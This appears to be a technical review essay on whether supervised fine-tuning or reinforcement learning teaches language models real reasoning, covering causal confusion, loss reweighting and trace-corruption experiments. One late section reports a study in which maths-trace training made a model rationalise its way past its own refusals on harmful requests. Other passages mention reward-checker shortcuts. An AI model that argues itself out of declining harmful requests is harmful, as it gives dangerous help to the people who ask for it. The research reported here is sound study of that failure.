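An imitator can observe what an expert did and what was visible, but not which of the visible things the expert was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. Its training loss is low, but on the road it fails to brake, because the light only comes on after the car has braked. When trained with the dashboard covered, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

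They reproduced the effect in the video game Pong by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. An imitator that could see this action predicted held-out expert moves better than one that could not, but it scored lower when it played. They also cite a simulated driving study in which a network that saw the car's recent path had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989), but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

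Research papers may contain a clue like the brake light. Authors usually write up the problem after choosing the method, and they may describe the gap in earlier work so that it leads to their solution. In a paper on pseudo-labelling, they might criticize earlier methods for ignoring a classifier's confidence in its own guesses. A model trained on contexts from finished papers, like Gu and colleagues' model, could predict the method from that criticism. A researcher who has not yet chosen a method would have no reason to make it.

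Feedback is a rival explanation for the driving failures. A driving imitator's actions change what it sees next, so small errors can lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work attributed the failures to this feedback and denied that causal confusion was the problem. It concludes that the problem, whatever it is called, remains unsolved, because no one has shown that a fix for one form of it works for another. It also describes a robot controller for which copying part of the input solves the imitation problem exactly, so more data would not remove the shortcut. A language model that proposes a method only once faces less feedback than a driving model does, though each token it writes becomes part of its input.

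De Haan and colleagues propose training a network that can act on any subset of the visible factors, then intervening to find the right subset. They can intervene by asking an expert what to do in selected situations, or by letting the candidate policies act in the environment and collect rewards. Both approaches can produce situations in which the brake light and the pedestrian no longer occur together. For the hospital, this would mean asking an expert about the 60 scans or trying pseudo-labelling on them.

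### What papers leave out

Selective publication can create the correlation. Suppose 120 labs with scarce labels try pseudo-labelling. It works in the 100 labs that have plenty of unlabelled images and fails in the other 20. If only the successful labs publish, the literature contains 100 papers in which scarce labels go with pseudo-labelling, but omits the 20 cases that show when it fails. Verma makes the same complaint about research on training language models, where failures are the most informative results but are seldom published. Papers that report successes also tend to include little about rejected options.

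Wei and Kim (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that such omissions can matter. Their model moves through a maze with W branches and cannot tell in advance which one leads to the target. Each branch is a chain of K stages, and L parallel passages cross each stage.

The SFT data contain only shortest paths, which never enter a wrong branch, so SFT does not change how the model behaves on its way out of one. After crossing back over a stage, the model chooses at random among one passage that leads further out and L passages that lead back into the dead end. The expected time to reach the target therefore grows in proportion to W × Lᴷ, where W is the number of branches and K is the number of stages. A model trained with RL, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for long paths, learns to go straight back, and its time grows in proportion to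 W × K. With three branches, three stages and five passages, these products are 375 and 9.

Wei and Kim prove that supervised training works if it uses the RL model's own paths, including the dead ends. A base model trained on those paths also needs time proportional to W × K. So the missing examples caused the failure, not the supervised loss. The proof concerns a very simple model whose only input is its last move, but it shows that SFT can teach a model to retreat from a mistake when the data contain retreats.

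### Supervised fine-tuning rewritten as reinforcement learning

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) look for SFT's weakness in its loss. They show that the SFT update can be written in the same form as the policy gradient, the direction in which RL changes the weights. The policy gradient is the average of R(y) ∇log π(y | x) over outputs y sampled from the model, where R(y) is the reward and ∇ gives the direction in weight space that raises a quantity fastest.

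For one training example with context x and published method y\*, SFT moves the weights along ∇log π(y\* | x). This equals a sum over all possible outputs in which only the published one counts:

∇log π(y\* | x) = Σ_y 1[y = y\*] ∇log π(y | x)

Here 1[y = y\*] is 1 if y is the published method and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y | x) gives

Σ_y π(y | x) × (1[y = y\*] / π(y | x)) × ∇log π(y | x)

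A sum weighted by π(y | x) is an average over the model's own outputs. The SFT update is therefore a policy gradient with the reward

R(y) = 1[y = y\*] / π(y | x)

Under this reward, any method other than the published one scores zero, however good it is. The reward for a match is one divided by the probability the model assigned to it, so a match with probability 0.5 scores 2 and one with probability 0.01 scores 100. Wu and colleagues argue that these large rewards make training unstable and cause the model to overfit rare examples.

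Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), a proposed remedy, multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. This shrinks the update for a token with probability 0.01 to a hundredth of its original size, and the update for a token with probability 0.9 to nine-tenths. On five mathematics tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 31.6% after DFT.

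The derivation is correct, but it explains less than it seems to, because SFT takes y\* from the data and never samples from the model. If it did sample, an output with probability 0.01 would earn its reward of 100 only once in 100 samples on average, so the large reward and the low probability would cancel. One experiment also suggests that the gain has another source. Weighting each whole output by its probability, as the formula implies, gave 15.8%, no better than no training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the tiny probabilities of whole outputs, which leave almost no training signal. Only weighting token by token gave the large improvement.

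The derivation also doesn't specify which parts of the context a model uses. On the 100 agreeing papers, the cue and the rule both give the published method a probability of 1, so both always get a reward of 1 and neither changes.

In practice, DFT strengthens what the model already finds likely. That can help in mathematics, where the base model may already have much of the ability it needs. But on factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

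DFT could make matters worse in the example with five exceptions. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common next token in the data. A model that used only the cue would go from proposing pseudo-labelling 95% of the time to always proposing it. When the model was still at 95%, DFT would multiply the updates from the five exceptional papers by 0.05, even though those papers are the only evidence for the rule. *PriFT* (2026) measured this self-reinforcing tendency and found it stronger under DFT than under SFT, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that DFT moves a model steadily further from its starting point. In a controlled test with synthetic data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT can beat SFT when the examples are too hard for the amount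 of data, but has trouble fitting very complex data.

A second theorem by Wang and colleagues compares SFT with RL when correct outputs earn 1, all others earn 0, and no penalty holds the model near its starting point. Under these conditions, the loss for basic policy gradient is identical to the SFT loss on the model's own correct outputs. RL's advantage then comes from exploration, because the model keeps producing correct examples that the original data lacked. For research methods, gaining this advantage requires a scorer that can recognise a good method even if no paper in the training set proposed it.

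### Learning when to revise

Exploration also exposes a model to its own mistakes, which may teach it when to abandon an attempt. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's reasoning into sampling, which produces an attempt, and decision, which either accepts the attempt or starts another. The same network does both. For the hospital, sampling might produce a plan to use pseudo-labelling, and a good decision would be to drop it because 60 unlabelled scans are too few.

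According to the hypothesis, SFT trains sampling but hardly trains decisions, because its loss is a sum over tokens. Three 200-token attempts contribute 600 terms to that sum, while the three decisions contribute only 3. In RL, a single reward for the whole output multiplies the terms for both attempts and decisions.

But this count does not distinguish SFT from RL. If all 603 terms are multiplied by the same reward, 600 of them still come from the attempts. The formal proof of imbalance concerns a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and Zhao and colleagues extend it to SFT because they consider the two objectives similar. A simpler explanation for the difference is that RL rewards a decision to retry only if the final answer is right, and that the mistakes in the rollouts are the model's own, whereas those in SFT data are usually someone else's.

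Zhao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on multiplication. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four-digit by five-digit problems, using either RL or SFT on traces that included retries. RL scored 92% and SFT 94% on three-digit by five-digit problems, but on three-digit by seven-digit problems RL scored 72% and SFT 4%. The RL model rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers even on hard problems, while the SFT model's rejection rate fell towards zero.

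They conclude that RL generalises better mainly because it improves decisions. Their own formula points the other way for the harder problems. If a model always keeps a correct answer, its accuracy is

p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

where p is the accuracy of a single attempt and q is the chance of rejecting a wrong answer. With q between 0.4 and 0.6, reaching 72% requires p to be between 51% and 61%. The SFT model's 4%, with q near zero, implies that p is about 4%. Raising its q to 0.6 would lift its accuracy only to about 9%. Most of the gap must therefore come from better attempts.

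The evidence that SFT models revise poorly is stronger. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues, who varied the share of corrections in SFT traces that turned a wrong answer into a right one. At shares of 0%, 50% and 100%, the trained models corrected their own wrong answers only about 4% to 6% of the time. Adding recoveries to the data was not enough here, although it was in Wei and Kim's maze.

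*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found a similar pattern in physics problems. SFT lowered the measured frequency of backtracking from 24.2 to 14.4, although the SFT model wrote longer traces. RL left the overall frequency almost unchanged but shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve.

### Rewards can fit more than one rule

RL has the same ambiguity as SFT when the cue and the reason always occur together in its problems. For example, if unlabelled images are plentiful in every RL problem, a model that always proposes pseudo-labelling earns the full reward every time, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

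If 5 problems in 100 are exceptions, a model that follows the cue gets an average reward of 0.95, and one that follows the rule gets 1. But RL can reinforce the right answer to an exception only if some rollout contains it. If each rollout has a 1% chance of containing the right answer, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of including at least one that does. SFT has an advantage here because its training data include the right answer.

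The reward can also contain a shortcut. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes three robot tasks in which reward models learned from human preferences relied on the wrong features, even after many comparisons. A program that checks answers avoids some of these errors, but it may check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

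RL has an advantage when the reward comes from trying the method under varied conditions, which is the kind of intervention de Haan and colleagues recommend. If pseudo-labelling fails on the hospital's scans, an experiment can reveal the failure even if every published paper reports success, but a reward for resembling a published method cannot.

### The effect of earlier training

When the examples fit several rules, the model's earlier training can determine which one it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. The first copy's documents explained them by affordability, and the second's by a liking for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical data expressing these preferences. Afterwards,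 the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

By the same reasoning, a base model that has read good explanations of pseudo-labelling might learn the rule from the 100 papers even though the papers do not require it. But explanations alone may not be reliable enough. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that training on explanations generalised inconsistently to principles that the fine-tuning data left out. The training also worked less well when the researchers replaced documents that demonstrated the behaviour with documents that only described it, so some of the apparent benefit of explanations came from extra demonstrations.

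More varied examples can also help, because they are more likely to include cases where a cue and a reason lead to different answers. Yu and colleagues cite work in which SFT with reasoning traces and diverse prompts generalised better than RL. They suggest that poor generalisation after SFT may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit.

### The version that survives

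These arguments support the claim that if a cue and the real reason always occur together in the demonstrations, a low loss is no evidence that the model has learned the reason. They do not show that SFT can teach only imitation. Published papers are especially prone to this problem because they leave out so many failed attempts. RL has the same problem unless its tasks include cases where the usual method fails and its scorer can detect the failure.

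If this is right, adding well-documented failures to the training papers should make SFT models more likely to change their proposals when the usual method would not work. RL that rewards models only for matching published successes should help much less.

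## Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

The view that SFT teaches only imitation takes its slogan from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the paper used a card game, Points24, and navigation tasks, and scores on versions that differed from the training data fell continuously during SFT. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that these tasks were synthetic and that the SFT data had no long reasoning traces. A model trained only on situations and short answers has little to learn except which answers go with which situations.

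Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. RL improved general reasoning more than SFT did, and SFT even lowered scores on some general tasks. This design is useful because a model cannot answer a chemistry question by recalling the solution to a mathematics problem. Two studies from 2026 used the same design and reached more favourable conclusions about SFT.

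### Stopping too early

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written a long reasoning trace and a solution for each problem. They kept only solutions with the correct final answer.

They first repeated Huan and colleagues' procedure, with a single pass through the data (one epoch), and the initial results agreed with the slogan. The score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 14.7% to 44.3%. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose only from 41.8% to 44.6%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

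Then they trained for eight epochs, or 640 updates of the weights. These are the average scores from three runs:

| Test | Before training | 20 updates | 80 updates | 640 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

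Scores outside mathematics dropped sharply in the first quarter of an epoch, recovered, and ended above where they started. Most of the improvement came after the first epoch.

Answer length helps explain the dip. The average answer to a GPQA question grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 after 20 updates, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. The test cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so many of the early ones probably stopped before the model reached a conclusion. The model also picked up the style of careful reasoning before its accuracy improved. Ren and colleagues counted phrases that signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "try again", and found that in wrong answers to GPQA questions they appeared 25.7 times per 1,000 tokens after 40 updates, but only 9.9 times at the end.

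The recovery was sometimes incomplete. Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from another family, improved from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3% by the end. Training can also go on too long. Training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 16 epochs, with a constant learning rate twice as high, made it worse even at mathematics.

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues trained one model on about 2,500 examples eight times and another on all 20,480 once, with the same batch size and number of updates. The model that saw repeated examples scored 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for the other. Repetition improved performance in a subject that the examples did not cover, even though it might be expected to encourage memorising.

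Some of the gains probably come from SFT teaching models to finish their answers and format them correctly. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%, but the base models Gemma3-27B and InternLM2.5-20B scored 8.2% and 20.9%. Scores below chance suggest that a model often fails to finish or to put its answer in the form that the scoring program expects. InternLM rose to 41.4% after training on long traces, but also to 35.7% after training on the same solutions without the traces. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model started well above chance, and training on the solutions alone raised its score only to 48.3%, so most of its gain must have come from something in the traces.

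### What the demonstrations contain

Ren and colleagues trained the same model on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. Three contain the same mathematics problems with different solutions. The fourth comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
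|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long traces | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the traces | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Solutions written by people | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long traces | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

(Ren and colleagues report both 44.1% and 41.8% as the untrained model's score on GPQA.)

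The Countdown result is hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT teaches only correlations between problems and answers. The game involves no geometry, science or programming, so the model cannot have learned from it which solutions go with which physics problems. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general procedures, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a mistake.

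Scientific logic requires more than such procedures. A model with a habit of checking might check whether pseudo-labelling suits a hospital with only 60 unlabelled scans, but it could not learn from Countdown that 60 is too few. That knowledge has to come from elsewhere, most likely the base model. Consistent with this, training on Countdown raised InternLM, which was weaker at mathematics to begin with, only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500.

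Training on solutions written by people lowered all four scores. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the quality of these solutions, which often skip steps. But the other solutions to the same problems came from a model in the same family as the one being trained, so they were probably also closer to what it would have written itself. The effects of these two differences can't be separated in this comparison.

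Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that it matters how close the SFT data is to the model being trained. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They then used SFT to train one fresh copy of the original model on the RL-trained model's solutions and another on solutions by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. Each SFT dataset had one correct solution per problem.

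The resulting models all did about as well on mathematics as the one trained with RL. On 12 tests of other subjects, RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on the stronger model's solutions raised it to only 34.9, while SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions raised it to 38.7. SFT on a mixture of the two, with 70% of the solutions from the RL-trained model and 30% from the stronger one, raised it to 40.1.

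Hou and colleagues also found that SFT produced better general scores when they kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. GRPO makes a similar selection automatically, because a problem provides no training signal when every rollout fails. Part of RL's usual advantage may therefore come from skipping problems that are too hard, which people could also do when preparing SFT data.

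### Equal numbers of rollouts

SFT had only one solution per problem, far less data than GRPO, which samples eight rollouts per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT data in two steps, again using the RL-trained model to write the solutions. First, they gave SFT as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had found, 39,623 in total. This brought the general score to just below that of RL. Then they added 98,641 solutions with wrong final answers, so that SFT also matched RL in the total number of solutions. The score was then 43.7, compared with 43.8 for RL.

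Replacing a tenth of the data with solutions from Qwen3-14B raised the score to 44.4. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT with well-chosen data generalises better than RL. But each of these averages has a standard error of about 0.4, which doesn't include variation between training runs, so a difference of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. It is safer to call both results ties.

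More data also means more updates, so Hou and colleagues tested SFT on a smaller set of solutions, repeated until the computation roughly matched. The general scores were lower, which suggests that the extra solutions helped because they differed from one another. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition beats variety. One possible explanation is that long traces from another model take several passes to learn, whereas solutions from a close relative of the model take only one. No experiment has tested this directly.

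Surprisingly, the wrong solutions did no harm, even though they made up 71% of the largest dataset. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade the steps in samples of 10,000 wrong solutions. One rated the steps entirely or mostly correct in 91% of the solutions, and the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with correct ones left the general score almost unchanged, at 43.4.

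This is mildly encouraging for scientific papers, because it suggests that failed attempts can be useful training material. But Hou and colleagues' data doesn't mark the wrong solutions as wrong. A model trained on them may learn more ways to approach a problem without learning when an approach fails. In the example of scarce labels, a failed use of pseudo-labelling that wasn't marked as a failure would give the model one more demonstration of the method.

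#### SFT with help from RL

The two methods received equal numbers of rollouts, but from different sources. GRPO started with rollouts from an untrained model and had to improve on them. SFT copied the finished RL-trained model, which wrote 90% of the data in the best mixture. When Hou and colleagues took all the solutions from Qwen3-14B instead, the same number of rollouts gave a score of only 36.7. The experiment shows that SFT can transfer what a model has learned through RL, as it did in Wei and Kim's maze, but not that SFT could have produced the same result without RL.

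Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO in a setup where SFT did not depend on an RL-trained copy of the same model, and SFT scored much higher. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems as SFT and for the same number of updates, 640. The better of two GRPO versions scored 19.7% on AIME24 and 51.2% on GPQA, against 66.0% and 63.3% for SFT. However, the SFT model was trained to imitate long traces from a 32-billion-parameter model, while the GRPO model received only a reward for its own attempts. Ren and colleagues also did not match total computation, and they warn against reading the result as a general ranking of the two methods.

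So SFT on a stronger model's solutions beat RL in one study and lost badly in the other. The training schedules may partly explain the difference. Hou and colleagues trained for one epoch with a learning rate of 0.00001. When Ren and colleagues used the same settings, their model's GPQA score did not improve, and its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 40.5%. Hou and colleagues may have stopped SFT on the stronger model's solutions during the dip.

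### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues suspected that larger datasets help because they include more unusual ways of solving problems. They had a language model, Qwen3-32B, label the methods in each solution, then merged the labels into a list of 138 methods. The list ranges from specific methods, such as the pigeonhole principle, to broad ones, such as "arithmetic operations". They counted a method as covered if it occurred at least 100 times in a dataset. A dataset with one solution per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and a dataset with eight solutions per problem covered 132.

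This increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dataset eight times larger will more often pass a fixed threshold of 100, even if the mix of methods stays the same.

Hou and colleagues also tested the idea more directly by training a model on solutions that used only the more common methods. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, this model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. A model whose training data included the rare methods used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. The second model therefore used rare methods both more often and more successfully, with the success rate rising from about 9% to 20%. But because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, 68 more correct answers would raise the score by only a little over half a percentage point. Rare methods therefore probably explain only a small part of the benefit of more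 data.

#### A theorem about coverage

To support the explanation, Hou and colleagues prove a theorem about a very small model with one attention layer, the component that determines which parts of the input affect the output. Each type of question has K correct answers, each with its own clue. The training questions contain a mixture of the clues, so any of the K answers is correct. In the SFT data, one answer is common and the rest are rare. RL rewards all correct answers equally.

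After training, both models almost always answer such questions correctly. But the RL model spreads its probability evenly over the K answers, while the SFT model has learned some much better than others. The difference appears on new questions that contain only one clue and therefore have only one correct answer:

- The RL model's chance of error shrinks in proportion to 1/K³ as K grows, whichever clue the question contains.
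- The SFT model does equally well if the required answer made up at least 1/log K of the SFT answers to that type of question.
- If the required answer made up at most 1/K of them, the SFT model is right no more than half the time.

Suppose most labs with scarce labels have both plenty of unlabelled images and a suitable pretrained network. They could use either pseudo-labelling, which needs the images, or the pretrained network, but nearly all choose pseudo-labelling. The hospital has only the network. A model trained with SFT on the labs' papers could fail there by choosing pseudo-labelling, while one trained with RL that rewarded both methods would succeed.

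The theorem guarantees less for SFT than Hou and colleagues' summary suggests. With K = 1,000, an answer must make up about 14% of the data to meet the condition for SFT. Since the shares add up to 100%, at most six of the 1,000 answers can meet it, whereas the guarantee for RL covers all of them. Collecting eight times as many solutions from the same source wouldn't change these shares, so the theorem supports balancing the methods in a dataset more than enlarging it.

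This model makes the task easy for RL. The calculation uses the exact average reward, so RL doesn't have to find rare answers by sampling. The links between clues and answers are also built in from the start, as if learned in earlier training. Neither SFT nor RL has to discover why a clue calls for a particular answer, which is what matters most for scientific logic.

### The base model

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of four sizes on the same mathematics traces. The 14-billion-parameter model gained most, and the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models gained less. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA, but rose from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro. That rise contradicts Ren and colleagues' statement that the smallest model's gains were marginal or negative on every test.

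The small model's answers to GPQA questions still averaged about 28,000 tokens at the end of training. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens. It was imitating a check, whereas the large model actually checked each candidate, confirmed the result in another way and stopped.

Ren and colleagues also measured how well the two models predicted the tokens of 11 long training traces. The large model most often did better on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which tend to mark a conclusion or a change of direction. Ren and colleagues conclude that the small model had learned the local calculations but not when to reconsider. That is plausible, but 11 traces is a small sample, and predicting when another model will write "wait" is a different skill from reconsidering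 at the right points in its own reasoning.

A model's gains depend on more than its number of parameters. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but gained far less from Countdown, probably because it had learned less mathematics beforehand. The demonstrations also need to suit the model. Yu and colleagues cite work in which small models learned more easily from shorter traces or from smaller teachers, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model may have failed partly because its demonstrations were long traces from a much larger model.

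The effect of the base model is another reason not to assume that results from the small models that propose research methods apply to larger ones. Ren and colleagues' own results only cover models of up to 27 billion parameters, well short of the largest models.

### Generalising in an unwanted direction

Transfer to new tasks can be harmful. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests, and another language model judged the answers. The 14-billion-parameter base model fully complied with 20.0% of the requests, compared with 23.3% after SFT on the mathematics solutions without traces and 53.7% after SFT with traces. The problems and final solutions were identical in both SFT datasets, so the traces must account for most of the increase.

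Ren and colleagues describe examples in which the trained model first notes that a request is dangerous, then gives itself a reason to continue, such as an educational purpose. A program that searches for such phrases found them in 6.3% of responses from the base model, 31.0% from the model trained without traces and 67.3% from the model trained with them. Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach the model to persist in solving problems, and that it then treats its own tendency to refuse as an obstacle.

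The phrases alone do not cause compliance, since training without traces made them five times as common but barely changed the compliance rate. The result still counts against the simple view that SFT memorises, because training only on mathematics changed how the model handled requests about weapons and fraud.

### A test on scientific argument

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems and number games, but this is rarely possible in science. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) applied SFT and then GRPO to tasks closer to scientific work, such as finding testable claims in grant proposals and replying to peer reviewers. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the reasoning for the SFT data after seeing the correct answers, much as in Gu and colleagues' study. Because RL always came after SFT, the experiments show what RL added but do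 not compare the two methods fairly.

The effect of adding reinforcement learning (RL) depended on the task. RL improved a 3-billion-parameter model on all four text classification tasks. A 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 19.5% to 51.5% at telling whether authors agree with a reviewer, but fell from 65.0% to 47.0% at telling whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, which is worse than guessing between the two answers.

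In one result, RL strengthened a shortcut. The model had to say whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and about 98% of the sentences are irrelevant. After RL, the smaller model's accuracy was 99.5%, but its F1 score, which also reflects how well the model finds the rarer answers, was 33.25%. If the F1 score is an average over the three answers, a program that always answered "irrelevant" would get exactly these scores. The SFT model was already close to doing this, with 95.0% and 32.48%, and RL raised its accuracy by making the shortcut more consistent.

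### Old abilities, new abilities and the training objective

RL can outperform SFT because it teaches a model more or because SFT makes the model forget more. Ren and colleagues note that many earlier comparisons start from models that already follow instructions, and measure how much of this ability remains after training. Such results are weak evidence about which method is better at teaching something new.

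The problem also affects Hou and colleagues' first comparison, although it starts from a base model. With one solution per problem, RL averaged about 5 points higher than SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions. Roughly three quarters of that difference comes from two of the 12 tests, MMLU-Pro and an extension of it. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten possible answers, so guessing would give about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. A model that had merely failed to learn science would not score so far below guessing, so this one probably did not give its answers in the form the test required, like the Llama model that seemed to lose its ability to program after SFT and regained it after RL.

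Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches anything new. Hou and colleagues cite one study that found RL makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, without enlarging the set of problems it can solve. They cite others that found RL does enlarge the set, at least after long training or when researchers also check the reasoning. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which SFT enlarged the set, counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeded. This makes sense if the demonstrations contain solutions that the model would almost never have produced on its own. On this measure, SFT may enlarge the set more than RL does.

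These experiments give little support to the idea that the SFT loss itself prevents a model from generalising. Ren and colleagues obtained large gains outside mathematics without changing the loss, while Hou and colleagues matched RL by changing only the data. But neither study shows that the two objectives are equivalent. A cleaner test would apply SFT to the rollouts that RL sampled, in the same order. Under the simple conditions of Wang and colleagues' theorem, SFT on the correct rollouts would be the same as basic RL, so any remaining difference would have to come from how RL uses the incorrect ones or limits its updates.

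The evidence that the data matter is stronger, because both studies changed the solutions while keeping the problems and the model the same. But this finding is the hardest to apply to scientific papers. Hou and colleagues could sample eight solutions to each problem and check the answers automatically, but a paper usually presents one method for its context. To give a model eight approaches to the hospital's problem, someone would have to write the other seven and find out which work.

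## Experiments that corrupt or hide the reasoning in the training data

Ren and colleagues' models improved much more when their training solutions came with long reasoning traces, but this result doesn't show which property of the traces helped. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) contrasts two explanations. A trace may help because it contains facts, operations and intermediate results that the model uses when it writes the answer. Or it may help because every extra token, whatever it is, gives the network another round of computation. In the second case, a model could benefit from a trace about pseudo-labelling without learning when pseudo-labelling works.

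Editing a trained model's traces is an awkward way to choose between these explanations, because an edited trace is also text the model would not have written. In a pilot check for the same paper, all 335 reworded traces differed from the model's likely output from the first token. The mismatched traces in Kumbhar and colleagues' CoGTRL experiment may have had the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by corrupting the traces before training, so the model learns to write corrupted traces itself.

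### Traces swapped between mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, a trace, and a path from the start to the goal.

The trace was a log of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* gives each cell it might visit a score f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A cell 5 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The algorithm always expands the lowest-scoring cell next, and the log records every cell it expands or adds to its list of cells to consider. A program can replay the log and find any illegal step, which is impossible with traces in ordinary prose.

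Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each maze kept its correct path but had the search log from a different maze. On new mazes of the type used in training, a model trained without traces solved 10.0%, one trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained with shuffled traces solved 83.3%.

Models trained on swapped traces sometimes did better on unfamiliar mazes too. The model trained on correct traces solved none of 1,000 cave-like mazes with loops, which the training mazes lacked, while the model trained on swapped traces solved 11.7%. In a second pair, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, the model with correct traces solved 62.1% of the cave-like mazes and the model with swapped traces solved 95.4%. The gap was about as large on new grids of the training type (56.2% against 89.1%), so the benefit of swapped traces in this pair was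 not specific to unfamiliar mazes.

Part of the advantage may have nothing to do with reasoning. The models with correct traces wrote malformed logs in 31% to 36% of their responses, compared with 4% to 10% for the models with swapped traces. A model that has to search the maze it was given can make mistakes in a long log, while one that writes a log for some other maze can always write a typical log.

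A swapped trace contains no information about the maze to be solved, so its benefit over no trace must come from elsewhere. It may come from extra computation. Thousands of tokens of search logs may also teach an untrained network how cells and coordinates relate to each other, which it would learn more slowly from short paths.

As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped more of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This may be because a model can read the path off its trace if all the training traces are correct, and must work from the maze alone if all are wrong. With a mixture, it has no reliable way to choose between the two.

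#### Right answers after invalid traces

Even the models trained only on correct traces sometimes found the right path after writing an invalid trace. On mazes of the training type, this happened in 2.3% of the first model's right answers and 18.9% of the second's. In another test, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new problems that needed traces of that length, 12% of its right answers had invalid traces, compared with 48% on problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

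The standard is strict because a single illegal step makes the whole trace invalid. A 4,000-token trace contains 800 operations at five tokens each. A model that got 999 out of 1,000 operations right would still write an invalid trace more than half the time. Many of the invalid traces may therefore be nearly correct searches.

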